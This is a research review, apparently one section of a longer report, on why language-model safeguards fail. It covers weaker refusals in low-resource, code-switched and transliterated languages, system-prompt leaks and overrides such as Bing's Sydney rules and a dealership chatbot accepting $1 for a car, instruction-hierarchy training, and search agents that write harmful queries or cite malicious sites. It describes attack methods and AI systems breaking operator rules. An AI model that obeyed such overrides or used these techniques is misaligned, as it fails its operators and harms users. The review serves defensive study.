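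In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) compared models' activations before and after safety training, using 5,000 sentences per language, half of them toxic. For Llama 2, they measured how much of the variation between sentences came from the difference between toxic and harmless ones. Training raised that share by 60 percentage points in English, but by only 27 in German, 20 in Hindi and 10 in Chinese. It apparently created a much clearer boundary between toxic and harmless sentences in English than in the other three languages.

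The study is limited as an explanation of failed refusals because it covered no low-resource languages and looked at toxic sentences, which differ from harmful requests. An insult is toxic but doesn't request anything, and a politely worded question about poisons can be harmful without containing any offensive words.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* reports a third piece of evidence. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the loss of separation relative to English correlated strongly with how often attacks succeeded.

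None of this contradicts the AUC results, because a gap can shrink without changing the order of the scores. The choice of harmless examples may matter more. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety benchmarks and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness, so a score that detected only topics such as weapons or hacking could separate them quite well.

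Verma and Bharadwaj tried a harder comparison, between toxic sentences and lightly edited harmless versions, often with only one or two tokens changed. The two groups remained distinct in English, but in Hindi they showed no clear separation either before or after safety training. If the same is true of requests, models may detect a dangerous subject in another language but miss the detail that makes a particular request harmful.

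### Four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a much weaker signal than Aziz and colleagues did. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that suited local life and ways of speaking.

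For each language, the researchers calculated the average shift in activations from harmless to harmful questions and compared it with the shift in English:

retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

where r_en is the English shift and r_L is the shift in the other language. An identical shift would give 100%, an unrelated one would give about 0%, and a negative value means that harmful questions moved slightly in the opposite direction. The corrected translations gave these results:

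| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%, which fits the refusal rates Aziz and colleagues measured. Llama refused 38.6% of harmful requests in Swahili and 9.8% in Amharic.

A small retained signal could still separate harmful from harmless questions if scores within each group varied little. A negative signal is harder to reconcile with the 23-language study. It means that harmful questions scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction, yet Aziz and colleagues found usable separation in both Swahili and Amharic. The choice of layer may explain some of the disagreement for Llama, where one team used layer 10 and the other layer 16, but it can't explain much for Qwen, where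 they used layers 15 and 16. The remaining differences are that the two teams used different questions and that Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages to find their direction. That direction probably depends less on the peculiarities of English, so English may be a poor reference point for measuring harm in other languages.

Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, since they observed activations without changing them. In one of their examples, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which points clearly away from poor comprehension. In other cases the models were plainly struggling, and native speakers found repeated prompts, corrupted Amharic script and, in Twi, unrequested Bible verses.

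### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Many multilingual people switch languages mid-sentence (code-switching) or type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters (transliteration) because it is quicker. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra tested both habits in 18 languages, along with ordinary translation and text translated an extra time. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, a model designed for multilingual use.

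Changing the script often had a larger effect than changing the language. The table shows how often two of the models failed to refuse harmful requests.

| Form of the request | Korean, Aya | Hindi, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation | 14% | 15% |
| Extra round of translation | 51% | 48% |
| Changed script | 98% | 99% |

Changing the script had the opposite effect in several other languages. The failure rate was 0% for French, and 0% for Yoruba in both Aya and Qwen. Mixing languages had a more consistent effect across high- and low-resource languages. With Yoruba mixed into English, Llama failed to refuse 82% of requests and Aya 62%.

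These figures are upper limits on harmful answers, because *Minionese* counts every reply that isn't a refusal. The researchers filtered out replies in the wrong language or with broken characters, but a fluent reply to a misunderstood question would still count. Misunderstanding seems especially likely when a model receives Korean in an unfamiliar script. Qwen's figures also need caution. Its failure rate for Russian in a changed script was 48 points below the English baseline, so that baseline must have been at least 48%, but Wang and colleagues measured 9.6% for the same model in English.

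Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra found support for both explanations, depending on how well resourced the language was. In languages such as Turkish and Indonesian, a classifier could still detect harmfulness from the activations, with an AUC of at least 0.85, even where the model often failed to refuse. They call this "subthreshold activation", and the film example is a case of it. In Yoruba and Zulu, AUC fell towards 0.5 in the later layers, which suggests that the information about harm had largely disappeared.

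That conflicts with the 23-language study, in which harmfulness remained readable in Yoruba in two of the same models. The harmless examples are again a likely reason. *Minionese* paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same sentence structure and about the same length, so the classifier couldn't rely on differences in style. The studies also used different layers, and information that is readable halfway through a model may be lost by the end.

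The two studies also disagree about the last step, from recognising harm to refusing. *Minionese* reports no case in which an adequate harm signal failed to produce a refusal. But Qwen often answered harmful requests even after Aziz and colleagues deliberately strengthened the signal. Its failures in Amharic suggest that a model can recognise harm and still not refuse.

The explanations for why mixing languages or changing the script weakens refusal are more speculative. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra propose that mixing languages disrupts how a model identifies the language it is reading, and that changing the script destroys the harm signal at an early stage. Their main measurements of activations used ordinary translations, so both ideas still need a direct test.

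### Tokens, translations and culture

Part of the failure may begin before the model's first layer, when text is split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers choose the set of tokens to suit their training text, so a common English word is usually one token, while an Amharic word may be split into many. The model then has to reassemble the meaning before it can judge the request. Oppong and colleagues warn that this splitting probably distorted their measurements for Amharic, since a garbled input would look like a missing harm signal.

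Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because refusal rates don't closely follow script. Tokenisers usually split Khmer and Burmese more finely than Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet. Yet Llama refused 44.8% of harmful requests in Khmer and 40.2% in Burmese, slightly more than in Swahili. None of these studies changed the tokeniser while keeping the rest of the model the same, so how much tokenisation contributes is unknown.

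Translation errors could also weaken refusals, since a mistranslated request may no longer sound harmful, and error rates can vary widely by language. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 17% of the Irish translations in the training data it examined were inaccurate, compared with no more than 2% in any other language.

In the 23-language study, Aziz and colleagues translated their requests back into English and scored how closely the results matched the originals, on a scale up to 100. Harmful requests in Khmer had the lowest score, 88, and those in Amharic scored 92. If bad translations were causing the failures, Llama should have refused fewer requests in Khmer than in Amharic, but it refused more than four times as many. The item-response study also found that translation quality explained very little of the variation between requests,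 and Oppong and colleagues found weak signals even after native speakers had corrected the translations. Still, translating back into English can hide awkward phrasing that a native speaker would notice.

The effect of cultural context is harder to assess. A model whose safety training consisted mostly of American examples may not recognise a threat expressed through a local proverb. Oppong and colleagues tested this by comparing their literal and localised questions. The two versions shifted activations in almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.95 or more on a scale where 1 is identical. The average probability that a model would begin a standard refusal was about 1% for both. The models were already failing on the literal versions, so cultural differences could do little to weaken their safeguards further.

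The refusal probabilities are a rough measure because they cover only a fixed list of phrases and miss refusals in an unexpected language. But the similarity of the activations supports the same conclusion, and suggests that localising the questions wasn't the main problem for these models.

Culture may matter more in languages that a model knows better. Aziz and colleagues also used IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, which includes local risks such as religious tensions and separatism. Without any adjustment, Gemma refused only 14.9% of IndoSafety's harmful requests, compared with 70.3% of the translated requests in the low-resource languages. But IndoSafety also covers subtler harms, such as misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots, and models might answer those requests just as readily in English. Without the same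 requests in English, it's hard to say how much of the drop comes from culture.

### Do larger models fail in the same way?

Models seem to use some of the same internal machinery to handle harmful requests in many languages. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing the internal connections responsible for producing harmful answers made those answers less common in all three models and all ten languages tested, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) found that English safety training carried over best to languages whose sentences a model could match accurately with their English translations. That study covered only high- and medium-resource languages, but it suggests why English safety training might give less protection in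 a language the model knows poorly.

Models still differ in how they represent safety and language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined Llama, Qwen and Gemma with sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into simpler features. In Llama and Qwen, the features linked to safe or harmful answers pointed in similar directions to those that identify the language, particularly in the late layers. In Gemma, the two sets of features were largely separate. This could help to explain why Gemma's refusals dropped least in low-resource languages, since its safety signal may depend less on the language of the request.

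Three models are too few to establish that link. Upadhyaya and Sikdar also trained their own autoencoders for Llama and Qwen but used publicly released ones for Gemma, so some of the difference may come from the autoencoders. None of the eight languages they tested has as little text available as Yoruba or Khmer.

Model size may also affect how well refusals carry over between languages. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that smaller models process different languages in a shared form that is closest to English, while larger models move into forms specific to each language. A larger model might therefore understand Swahili much better but make less use of what it learned from English refusals, or it might have enough capacity to learn about harm in both languages. Nearly all the measurements of harm signals described here come from models with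 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are much smaller than those behind the leading conversational search products. For closed models, usually only the developer can see the activations needed to check whether the same explanations hold.

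## Why do hidden instructions leak, and why can users override them?

Some users translate or reword a request in the hope that the safeguards won't detect it, while others challenge the operator's rules directly by adding competing instructions. Those rules sit in the system prompt, which reaches the model in the same input as the user's message. Users may want to read the rules or cancel them, and it was clear within a day of the new Bing's launch how hard it is to keep the rules hidden.

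### Bing's rules, one day after launch

Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023. The next day, Stanford University student Kevin Liu got the chatbot to print its system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). He used direct prompt injection, so he needed only the chat box.

The prompt gave the chatbot a codename, Sydney, and a long list of rules. Some dealt with style, such as keeping answers informative and logical. Others were safeguards, including rules to decline requests for jokes that could hurt a group of people and to avoid reproducing copyrighted song lyrics.

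Two of the rules required the chatbot to keep its codename secret and to refuse any request to see or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The chatbot broke both rules and, according to Jeffrey in *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection" attacks*, even called itself Sydney while telling Liu that it couldn't disclose the name.

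By Friday, Liu's original request had stopped working. He suspected that Microsoft had only adjusted a content filter, so he tried a different approach and got the rules again. On 14 February, Microsoft confirmed that the text was genuine and called it "part of an evolving list of controls".

### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

Until Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, nobody outside the company could be sure. The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka "Sydney"* warned that the chatbot might have made them up or that they might be out of date. A language model can easily write a plausible system prompt, since most system prompts contain similar advice about being helpful and declining harmful requests.

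The best early evidence that the leaked instructions were real came from a second student, Marvin von Hagen, who posed as an OpenAI developer. Jeffrey reports that the text he obtained matched Liu's word for word. A model picks its words partly at random, so it would be unlikely to generate the same long made-up list twice.

The codename Sydney also appeared outside the chat in November 2022, when a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about disturbing replies from a chatbot by that name. Fortune (2023) couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft said Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

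Matching copies are weaker evidence once a leak is public. A product that searches the web could find a published copy and repeat it, and a newer model may have seen the text in training. Even a genuine copy may be incomplete.

To confirm leaks across many products, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked the developer when they could, as they describe in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*. Otherwise, they sent the same request ten times and looked for text with a consistent meaning in at least seven replies. Two researchers then had to agree independently that the text was a leak. This test is reasonable, but a model could also produce the same generic rules seven times without copying them from hidden instructions.

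An operator can test whether a model is copying text from its hidden prompt by putting a random code in that prompt. A code of 16 case-sensitive letters and digits has 62¹⁶ possible values, or about 5 × 10²⁸, so a model that prints the right one must have copied it.

### Why the model can't simply obey the operator

Databases once had a similar problem. Suppose the film club's website has a search box for titles, and the software pastes whatever a member types into a database command. A member could then type characters that end the title and start a new command. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in.

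Programmers can prevent this by sending the database a command with a blank for the title, then sending the title separately. The database interprets the command before it receives the title, so it treats anything in the blank as a title to look up, even text that looks like a command.

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, draw this comparison and argue that language models lack such a division of privileges. The product labels each part of the input as coming from the operator, the user or a tool such as web search. But the labels are tokens too, and the model runs the same calculations on them as on everything else. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, call the labels conventions, not "architectural separation". A sentence in the user's message can therefore affect the answer more than a sentence in the system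 prompt.

The labels get their authority from training. Companies deliberately train models to favour higher-ranked instructions, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that ordinary training conversations add to the effect because the model almost always obeys the system prompt in them. But Serpa and colleagues cite work by Ye and colleagues (2026), who traced prompt injection to models judging where a text came from by how it sounds rather than by its label. That could explain why posing as a developer worked on Bing.

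Yang and colleagues looked for the failure inside the models' attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Each token *i* gets a relevance score *s*ᵢ, and its share of the attention is

*w*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*s*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*)

The shares add up to 1, so one token can gain attention only if others lose it. The exponential also magnifies differences in score, so a token that scores one point more than another gets 2.7 times as much attention, and one that scores three points more gets 20 times as much.

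In successful attacks, the model's attention moved from the operator's secrecy instruction to the user's request early in the reply, which Yang and colleagues call "attention drift". They added a short string of trained numbers after the instruction to pull attention back to it. This protected prompts about as well as the best existing defences, and the apps stayed more useful. The result supports their explanation, but the numbers may have worked in some other way.

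A model may also detect a conflict between instructions without resolving it in the operator's favour. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes tests of eight models with contradictory instructions about formatting, wording and style. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, others the user, and for the rest it made no difference which message an instruction came in. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but its activations indicated which instruction it would follow. Adjusting those activations raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. That experiment covered only one model and four conflicts, none of them about safety.

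### A leak doesn't cancel the rules

A film club member who gets the assistant to print its spoiler rule still doesn't know the ending, and the assistant may well refuse to tell him if he asks. To learn the ending, he has to make the assistant break the rule, which he can try without having read it.

Serpa and colleagues recount a 2023 case in which a customer gave a Chevrolet dealership's sales chatbot a new instruction about how to treat customers, without needing a copy of its system prompt. The chatbot then accepted $1 for a new Tahoe as a "legally binding offer".

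A leak doesn't always involve an override either. If the operator never asked for secrecy, a model that prints its prompt hasn't broken an instruction. Yang and colleagues found that about 52% of the apps that leaked had instructions against disclosure, so nearly half may have had no such rule. They conclude that these instructions offer limited protection. To measure that protection, they would also need to know how many of the apps that didn't leak had them.

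Still, a leak can make an override easier. A user who knows the exact rule can write an instruction aimed at its wording or look for cases it doesn't cover. Yang and colleagues also cite a vulnerability in the coding assistant Windsurf that could let an attacker use details from the leaked prompt to misuse one of its tools and steal configuration files.

A user who overrides the system prompt may still not get a harmful answer. For example, a user who cancels the operator's rule against advice on illegal drugs still has to get past refusal training and any safety classifiers. But added instructions can make refusal training fail, because they exploit competing objectives there too.

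### How many prompts leak?

Most apps leak their hidden instructions, at least among those that outside developers build on the large AI platforms. Yang and colleagues tested 200 apps on each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. Of the 1,200 apps, 1,064 leaked their instructions, with rates ranging from 81% to 93.5% across the platforms. All the leaked instructions revealed how the app worked, and some revealed more.

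| Also found in the leaked prompt | Share of leaking apps |
|---|---|
| Details of workflows and tools | 5.1% |
| Private documents | 4.7% |
| Developers' personal details | 2.9% |
| Passwords, keys or similar access secrets | 1.6% |
| The platform's own rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% |

The 1.6% amounts to about 17 apps. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a paid map service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. All six platforms acknowledged the reports, but only Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem's severity, both as medium.

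Serpa and colleagues tested models directly through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. They gave each of 363 models a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it. An AI agent, guided by a researcher, then tried to get the code. Seventeen models couldn't be tested, and the agent succeeded with 296 of the other 346, or 86%.

The attacker could keep trying and needed only one success, so the result shows that most of these models will reveal a secret at least once, but not how often a typical attempt works. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might be less likely to reveal a credit card number. Many of the models were cheap or specialised, such as those built for role-play, although the 296 included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

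Of 300 successes, including four on models released later, 170 involved a language other than English, even though the order had specifically ruled out revealing the code through translation. These counts don't show that changing language works better than other methods, because the agent started with a translation method and dropped each model once it had the code. Models that would have revealed the code under any method were therefore counted as translation successes. French accounted for 119 of the 170, perhaps for a similar reason.

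### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI's main answer has been to train models to follow an order of authority, known as an instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues at the company introduced the method in 2024. They ranked the system prompt above the user's message, and the user's message above anything from tools or web pages.

A model that ignored all lower-ranked instructions would be useless, so its training needed two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions were compatible. A single request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, was split into parts at different ranks, and the model learned to write the same poem as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, and the model learned to answer as though it had never seen the lower one, or to refuse if it couldn't continue.

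They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and reported that its defence against prompt extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the training included no jailbreaks. Just describing the hierarchy in the system prompt worked much less well. But the trained model became more likely to refuse harmless messages that resembled attacks, and harmless questions about its own instructions.

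The first public results were less impressive. OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini, and in July 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that it had little effect on common prompt injections. In *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini*, Willison quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions are "still not a security boundary".

OpenAI has since added a rank for developers who build on its models, between the system prompt and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a process of elimination. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the ranks from the top. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that rank *i* would accept, then

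Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies are in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none are

The film club's operator removes every reply that gives away an ending, and the model chooses from the rest. If a member asks for an answer in Finnish, the model picks one of the many remaining replies in Finnish. If he asks for the ending, the model ignores the request because none of the remaining replies reveals it.

To train GPT-5-Mini on this rule, Guo and colleagues had another model write conflicting messages, test them on GPT-5-Mini and improve them. They kept the tasks simple enough for a short program to grade, such as keeping a PIN secret or never using a certain word. Using automated judges instead would have been risky. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that such judges often prefer an answer that follows the user and breaks the system prompt, and that most of them did worse than random guessing on one group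 of conflicts.

The training raised GPT-5-Mini's score from 84% to 95% on a separate set of conflicts between system and user instructions. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the model, usually offering a bounty of $510 for each combination of model and task type.

| Version | Tasks on which an attacker succeeded | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 1.5% |
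| After training | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second copy checking replies | 7.1% | 0.2% |

This is a large improvement against determined attackers. But they averaged 52 attempts per task on the trained model, so even with a 0.4% chance of success per attempt, they succeeded on more than one task in ten.

The training made the model slightly worse in ordinary use. Its human-style preference scores fell, and its win rate in a comparison of chat answers dropped from 71% to 66%. The training also had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden, because without them the model's helpfulness score on safety tests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

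### How often do users override operators now?

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison and comes from HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products. It tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user instructions, running each five times. On average, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time. The table shows some of the results, with a separate column for rules against disclosing information.

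| Model | All conflicts | Disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 68.5% |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.8% | 78.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 56.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 82.0% |

A good overall score can hide a weakness, as Grok's does. Compliance also depended on the kind of rule. Models kept to permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time, but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53.2% of the time. Some failures were closer to oversights than successful overrides, since the user in some tests never asked the model to break a rule. For instance, the operator might forbid the word "example" and the user might innocently ask for a couple of examples.

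Adding a warning to disregard attempts to override the operator's rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on 99 conflicts where the user openly asked for a violation. Secrecy instructions have a poor record in real apps, perhaps because a person trying to extract a prompt can keep changing the request until one works, whereas McCauley and colleagues used fixed messages.

OpenAI reports much lower failure rates for its latest models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of automated direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 99.99%, or one failure in 10,000. These are real gains, but the scores are now too high for the test to be useful in comparing better models. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so a person with an unfamiliar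 method might succeed more often. The figures also count attempts in OpenAI's test environments, and TechRepublic notes that they don't measure the chance of a breach in a live product.

### Should operators publish their prompts?

If most prompts leak anyway, operators might as well consider publishing them. Serpa and colleagues point to collections on the code-sharing site GitHub that already contain the prompts of more than 30 AI products. An official copy would let users see which rule caused a refusal and let journalists verify supposed leaks. It would also discourage developers from putting passwords in the prompt.

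The commercial objection is strongest for small developers. Some apps are little more than a well-written prompt on top of another company's model, and Yang and colleagues found that a leaked prompt was enough to copy the app. A leak would do much less harm to a company with its own model and search engine.

Another objection to publishing prompts is that they may reveal how the product detects attacks. But only 0.8% of the leaking apps revealed rules of this kind, and an operator could keep those rules in a separate filter and publish the rest. Anthropic already publishes only part of Claude's system prompt.

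On balance, the companies behind the large search products should probably publish their rules about what the assistant will and won't do. But outsiders can't easily confirm that the published rules are the ones in use, and publishing a rule doesn't make it harder to override.

### What belongs outside the prompt

An operator should write its prompt as though users will read it, whether or not it publishes the prompt. The travel planner's developer could have kept the map key in the app's own software, so that users could not extract it from the model. The model would request a route between two places, the software would add the key and contact the map service, and the model would receive only the route.

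Permissions work the same way. Suppose some of the film club's recordings are for paying members only. The operator could state this rule in the system prompt and give the model access to every recording, but then one successful override would expose them all. It is much safer for the software to check the member's account first and give the model only the recordings the member may watch.

Serpa and colleagues recommend this kind of fixed check for any behaviour that matters, and advise against letting a language model alone make decisions with serious consequences. For example, a sales chatbot could still discuss prices while ordinary software rejected any offer below the dealer's minimum.

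Fixed checks are less useful against harmful answers, because software can withhold a key or a recording but not what the model learned in training. If the model has learned how a famous film ends, the operator has to rely on the model not to reveal the ending, or on a classifier to detect when it does.

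## What does adding web search change?

An operator can keep a password or a private recording away from the model, but a conversational search product has to show the model web pages that strangers wrote. This adds three ways for the safeguards to fail. If a member asks the film club's assistant for an ending, the model may write a search query for the ending itself. It may repeat the ending from a retrieved review, even if it would have refused without one. Or it may open a page where someone has planted an instruction to reveal endings, and follow that instruction.

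Retrieved pages can also harm people who asked for nothing harmful. Someone looking for ordinary software may get a link to a malicious copy.

### Why search training can weaken refusals

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to search. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A common method gives the model a point when its final answer to a factual question matches the correct one. The questions are harmless, so the model never gets a point for refusing.

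*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects safety, using harmful requests from three collections. One of these is WildTeaming, whose requests already contain jailbreaks. The table shows unsafe rates for Qwen2.5 7B. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Version of the model | Redteaming Resistance Benchmark | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
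| No search | 16.2% | 14.3% | 81.7% |
| Can choose to search | 29.1% | 27.3% | 83.9% |
| Can choose, after search training with PPO | 32.4% | 36.3% | 87.3% |
| Can choose, after search training with GRPO | 23.0% | 20.0% | 78.8% |
| Always receives search results | 44.3% | 51.0% | 87.3% |

Before any search training, access to search nearly doubled the unsafe rate on the two sets of plain requests. Training with PPO raised the rate further, as it did in the 3-billion-parameter model, but training with GRPO lowered it. The claim that search training makes models more harmful therefore holds for PPO but not for GRPO. Search may affect larger models less, since access to it changed Qwen2.5 14B's unsafe rates on the plain requests by only about one percentage point.

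The search tool searched only a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so these failures didn't depend on finding instructions written for criminals. The results could be worse with access to the open web.

On plain requests, answers were most often harmful when the model had written at least one unsafe query. That doesn't prove that the queries caused the harm, because the worst requests would tend to produce both unsafe queries and unsafe answers. Most of the harmful answers evidently didn't depend on an unsafe search, since blocking the unsafe queries lowered the PPO-trained model's unsafe rate on the first collection only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents from the results lowered it only to 31.7%.

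*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness that ordinary tests would miss. This Oxford-led team is not the one that studied leaked prompts. After search training, Qwen models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before. They often searched for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of money laundering rather than the method.

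This held only while the model could begin its reply with a refusal. When a short added instruction made the model search first, it often wrote a series of harmful queries, each covering a different step of the task. Safety scores fell by as much as 69.6% for queries and 31.8% for whole answers. The effect appeared in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Competing objectives would explain this. Training on factual questions rewards search queries that closely match what the user asked, while safety training rewards queries that steer away from it. Consistent with this explanation, the activations behind search queries moved steadily towards a harmful direction as training went on. When Yang and colleagues added a penalty for this shift, queries became as safe as they had been before, and accuracy on factual questions did not fall.

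GRPO did more damage than PPO in Yang and colleagues' tests but less in Zhan and colleagues'. The two studies used different training questions and different measures of harm, so calling either algorithm safer would be premature.

### Scoring each search query

Zhan and colleagues' own remedy was to mix 12,204 harmful requests into the training and score the model's searches as well as its answers. For a well-formatted reply to one of these requests, the PPO version's total reward was

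R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (sum of 0.9ᵗ⁻¹*v*ₜ over the queries)]

where F is −1.5 for an unsafe answer and between 1 and 4 for a safe one, depending on how helpful it is. The number *v*ₜ is +1 if query *t* is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. The factor 0.9ᵗ⁻¹ makes later queries count slightly less.

Suppose the model writes two queries and then a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3. If both queries are safe, the reward is 0.5 × (3 + 0.019), or about 1.51. If the first is unsafe, the reward is 0.5 × (3 − 0.026), or about 1.49. The difference is small, but the model receives the query score at the end of the query, which may help training connect the score with that query.

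On the 7-billion-parameter model, the full method cut the PPO-trained agent's unsafe rates by more than 90% on all three collections (from 32.4% to 2.2%, from 36.3% to 0.2% and from 87.3% to 1.9%), and accuracy on factual questions didn't fall. The 3-billion-parameter model improved much less. Its rates dropped by 72%, 76% and 45%, and it still gave harmful answers to almost half of the WildTeaming requests.

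Removing the query score raised the larger model's unsafe rate on the first collection from 2.2% to 8.9%. But a simpler version that rewarded safe answers and ignored queries and helpfulness reached 3.0%, mostly through flat refusals. Its safe answers averaged 1.84 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 2.69 for the full method. The query score seems most useful for keeping a model informative while it becomes safer.

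These results may somewhat overstate how well the method works. The same judge model supplied the training scores and graded the final tests, so the trained model could have learned what that judge misses. The usefulness tests consisted of trivia, so they don't measure whether the model now refuses harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

Checking queries also misses cases where a harmless query leads to an unsafe page. *When Search Goes Wrong*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, describes an automated tester that writes innocent-looking queries to get models with web search to cite unsafe pages.

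### Warnings that make an answer more harmful

A retrieved page can weaken a refusal even when it opposes the harmful act. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages that ranged from condemning the act to helping with it. They gave the pages to eight open models and had GPT-4o score each reply from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance.

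| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| An irrelevant page | 1.72 |
| A relevant page opposing the act | 2.25 |
| A relevant page enabling the act | 2.91 |

Harmful pages raised the score most, but pages of warnings and counterarguments also raised it in seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable in five. Nawal and colleagues describe this as a 25% increase. The rise of 0.45 points is more useful, because a percentage means little on a scale that starts at 1.

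The weaker refusals must depend on the subject of the page, not only on the prompt's instruction to answer from it. Irrelevant pages came with the same instruction and did not weaken the refusals.

The warning pages often did not contain the harmful details that appeared in the replies. In one case, a model refused to write a bomb threat until it received a fire warden's page about evacuation and reporting, and then wrote a detailed one. The page probably drew the model's attention to the subject, and the model supplied the details from its training. When the researchers masked the subject's keywords but left the page's disapproving tone, refusals returned.

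Timing also affected the score. When the model fetched the page for a harmless message and received the harmful request afterwards, the average across all relevant pages fell from 2.66 to 2.44. A model that has already started to act on a request may be less likely to refuse it.

Closed models showed the same pattern much more weakly. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. All of these models are old now. The finding doesn't show that warning pages noticeably weaken current products, but it is a good reason to test those products with search switched on.

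Filtering pages by content is also hard. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged only 39.4% of the pages that directly enabled a harmful act. When it was given the harmful request alongside the page, it flagged 86.1% of the pairs, including those with warning pages. When the request was a neutral one to summarise the same pages, it flagged 35.0%. The classifier's output depended mostly on the request, so a user who hides the purpose can get past it.

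### Malicious websites in seven products

*Unsafe LLM-Based Search* (Luo et al., final version August 2025) examines the danger to ordinary users of ChatGPT Search, Copilot, Perplexity Pro, Grok, Kimi, Doubao and TextCortex.

The researchers took malicious websites from three security databases, PhishTank, ThreatBook and LevelBlue. A language model reduced each site's title and headings to five keywords, and the team kept 100 of these lists. GPT-4o then turned each list into a natural question. For a third kind of query, the researchers entered web addresses that the products had already returned.

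Every search started from a site known to be malicious, so the overall rate of 47% risky responses measures how products behave when a search leads towards such sites. Ordinary searches should produce far fewer risky responses.

Where the link appears also matters. For keyword searches, 61 of ChatGPT Search's 100 responses contained a risky link, but only 21 had one in the answer itself, with or without a warning. The other 40 had one only in the list of sources. Grok put risky links in 41 answers without a warning.

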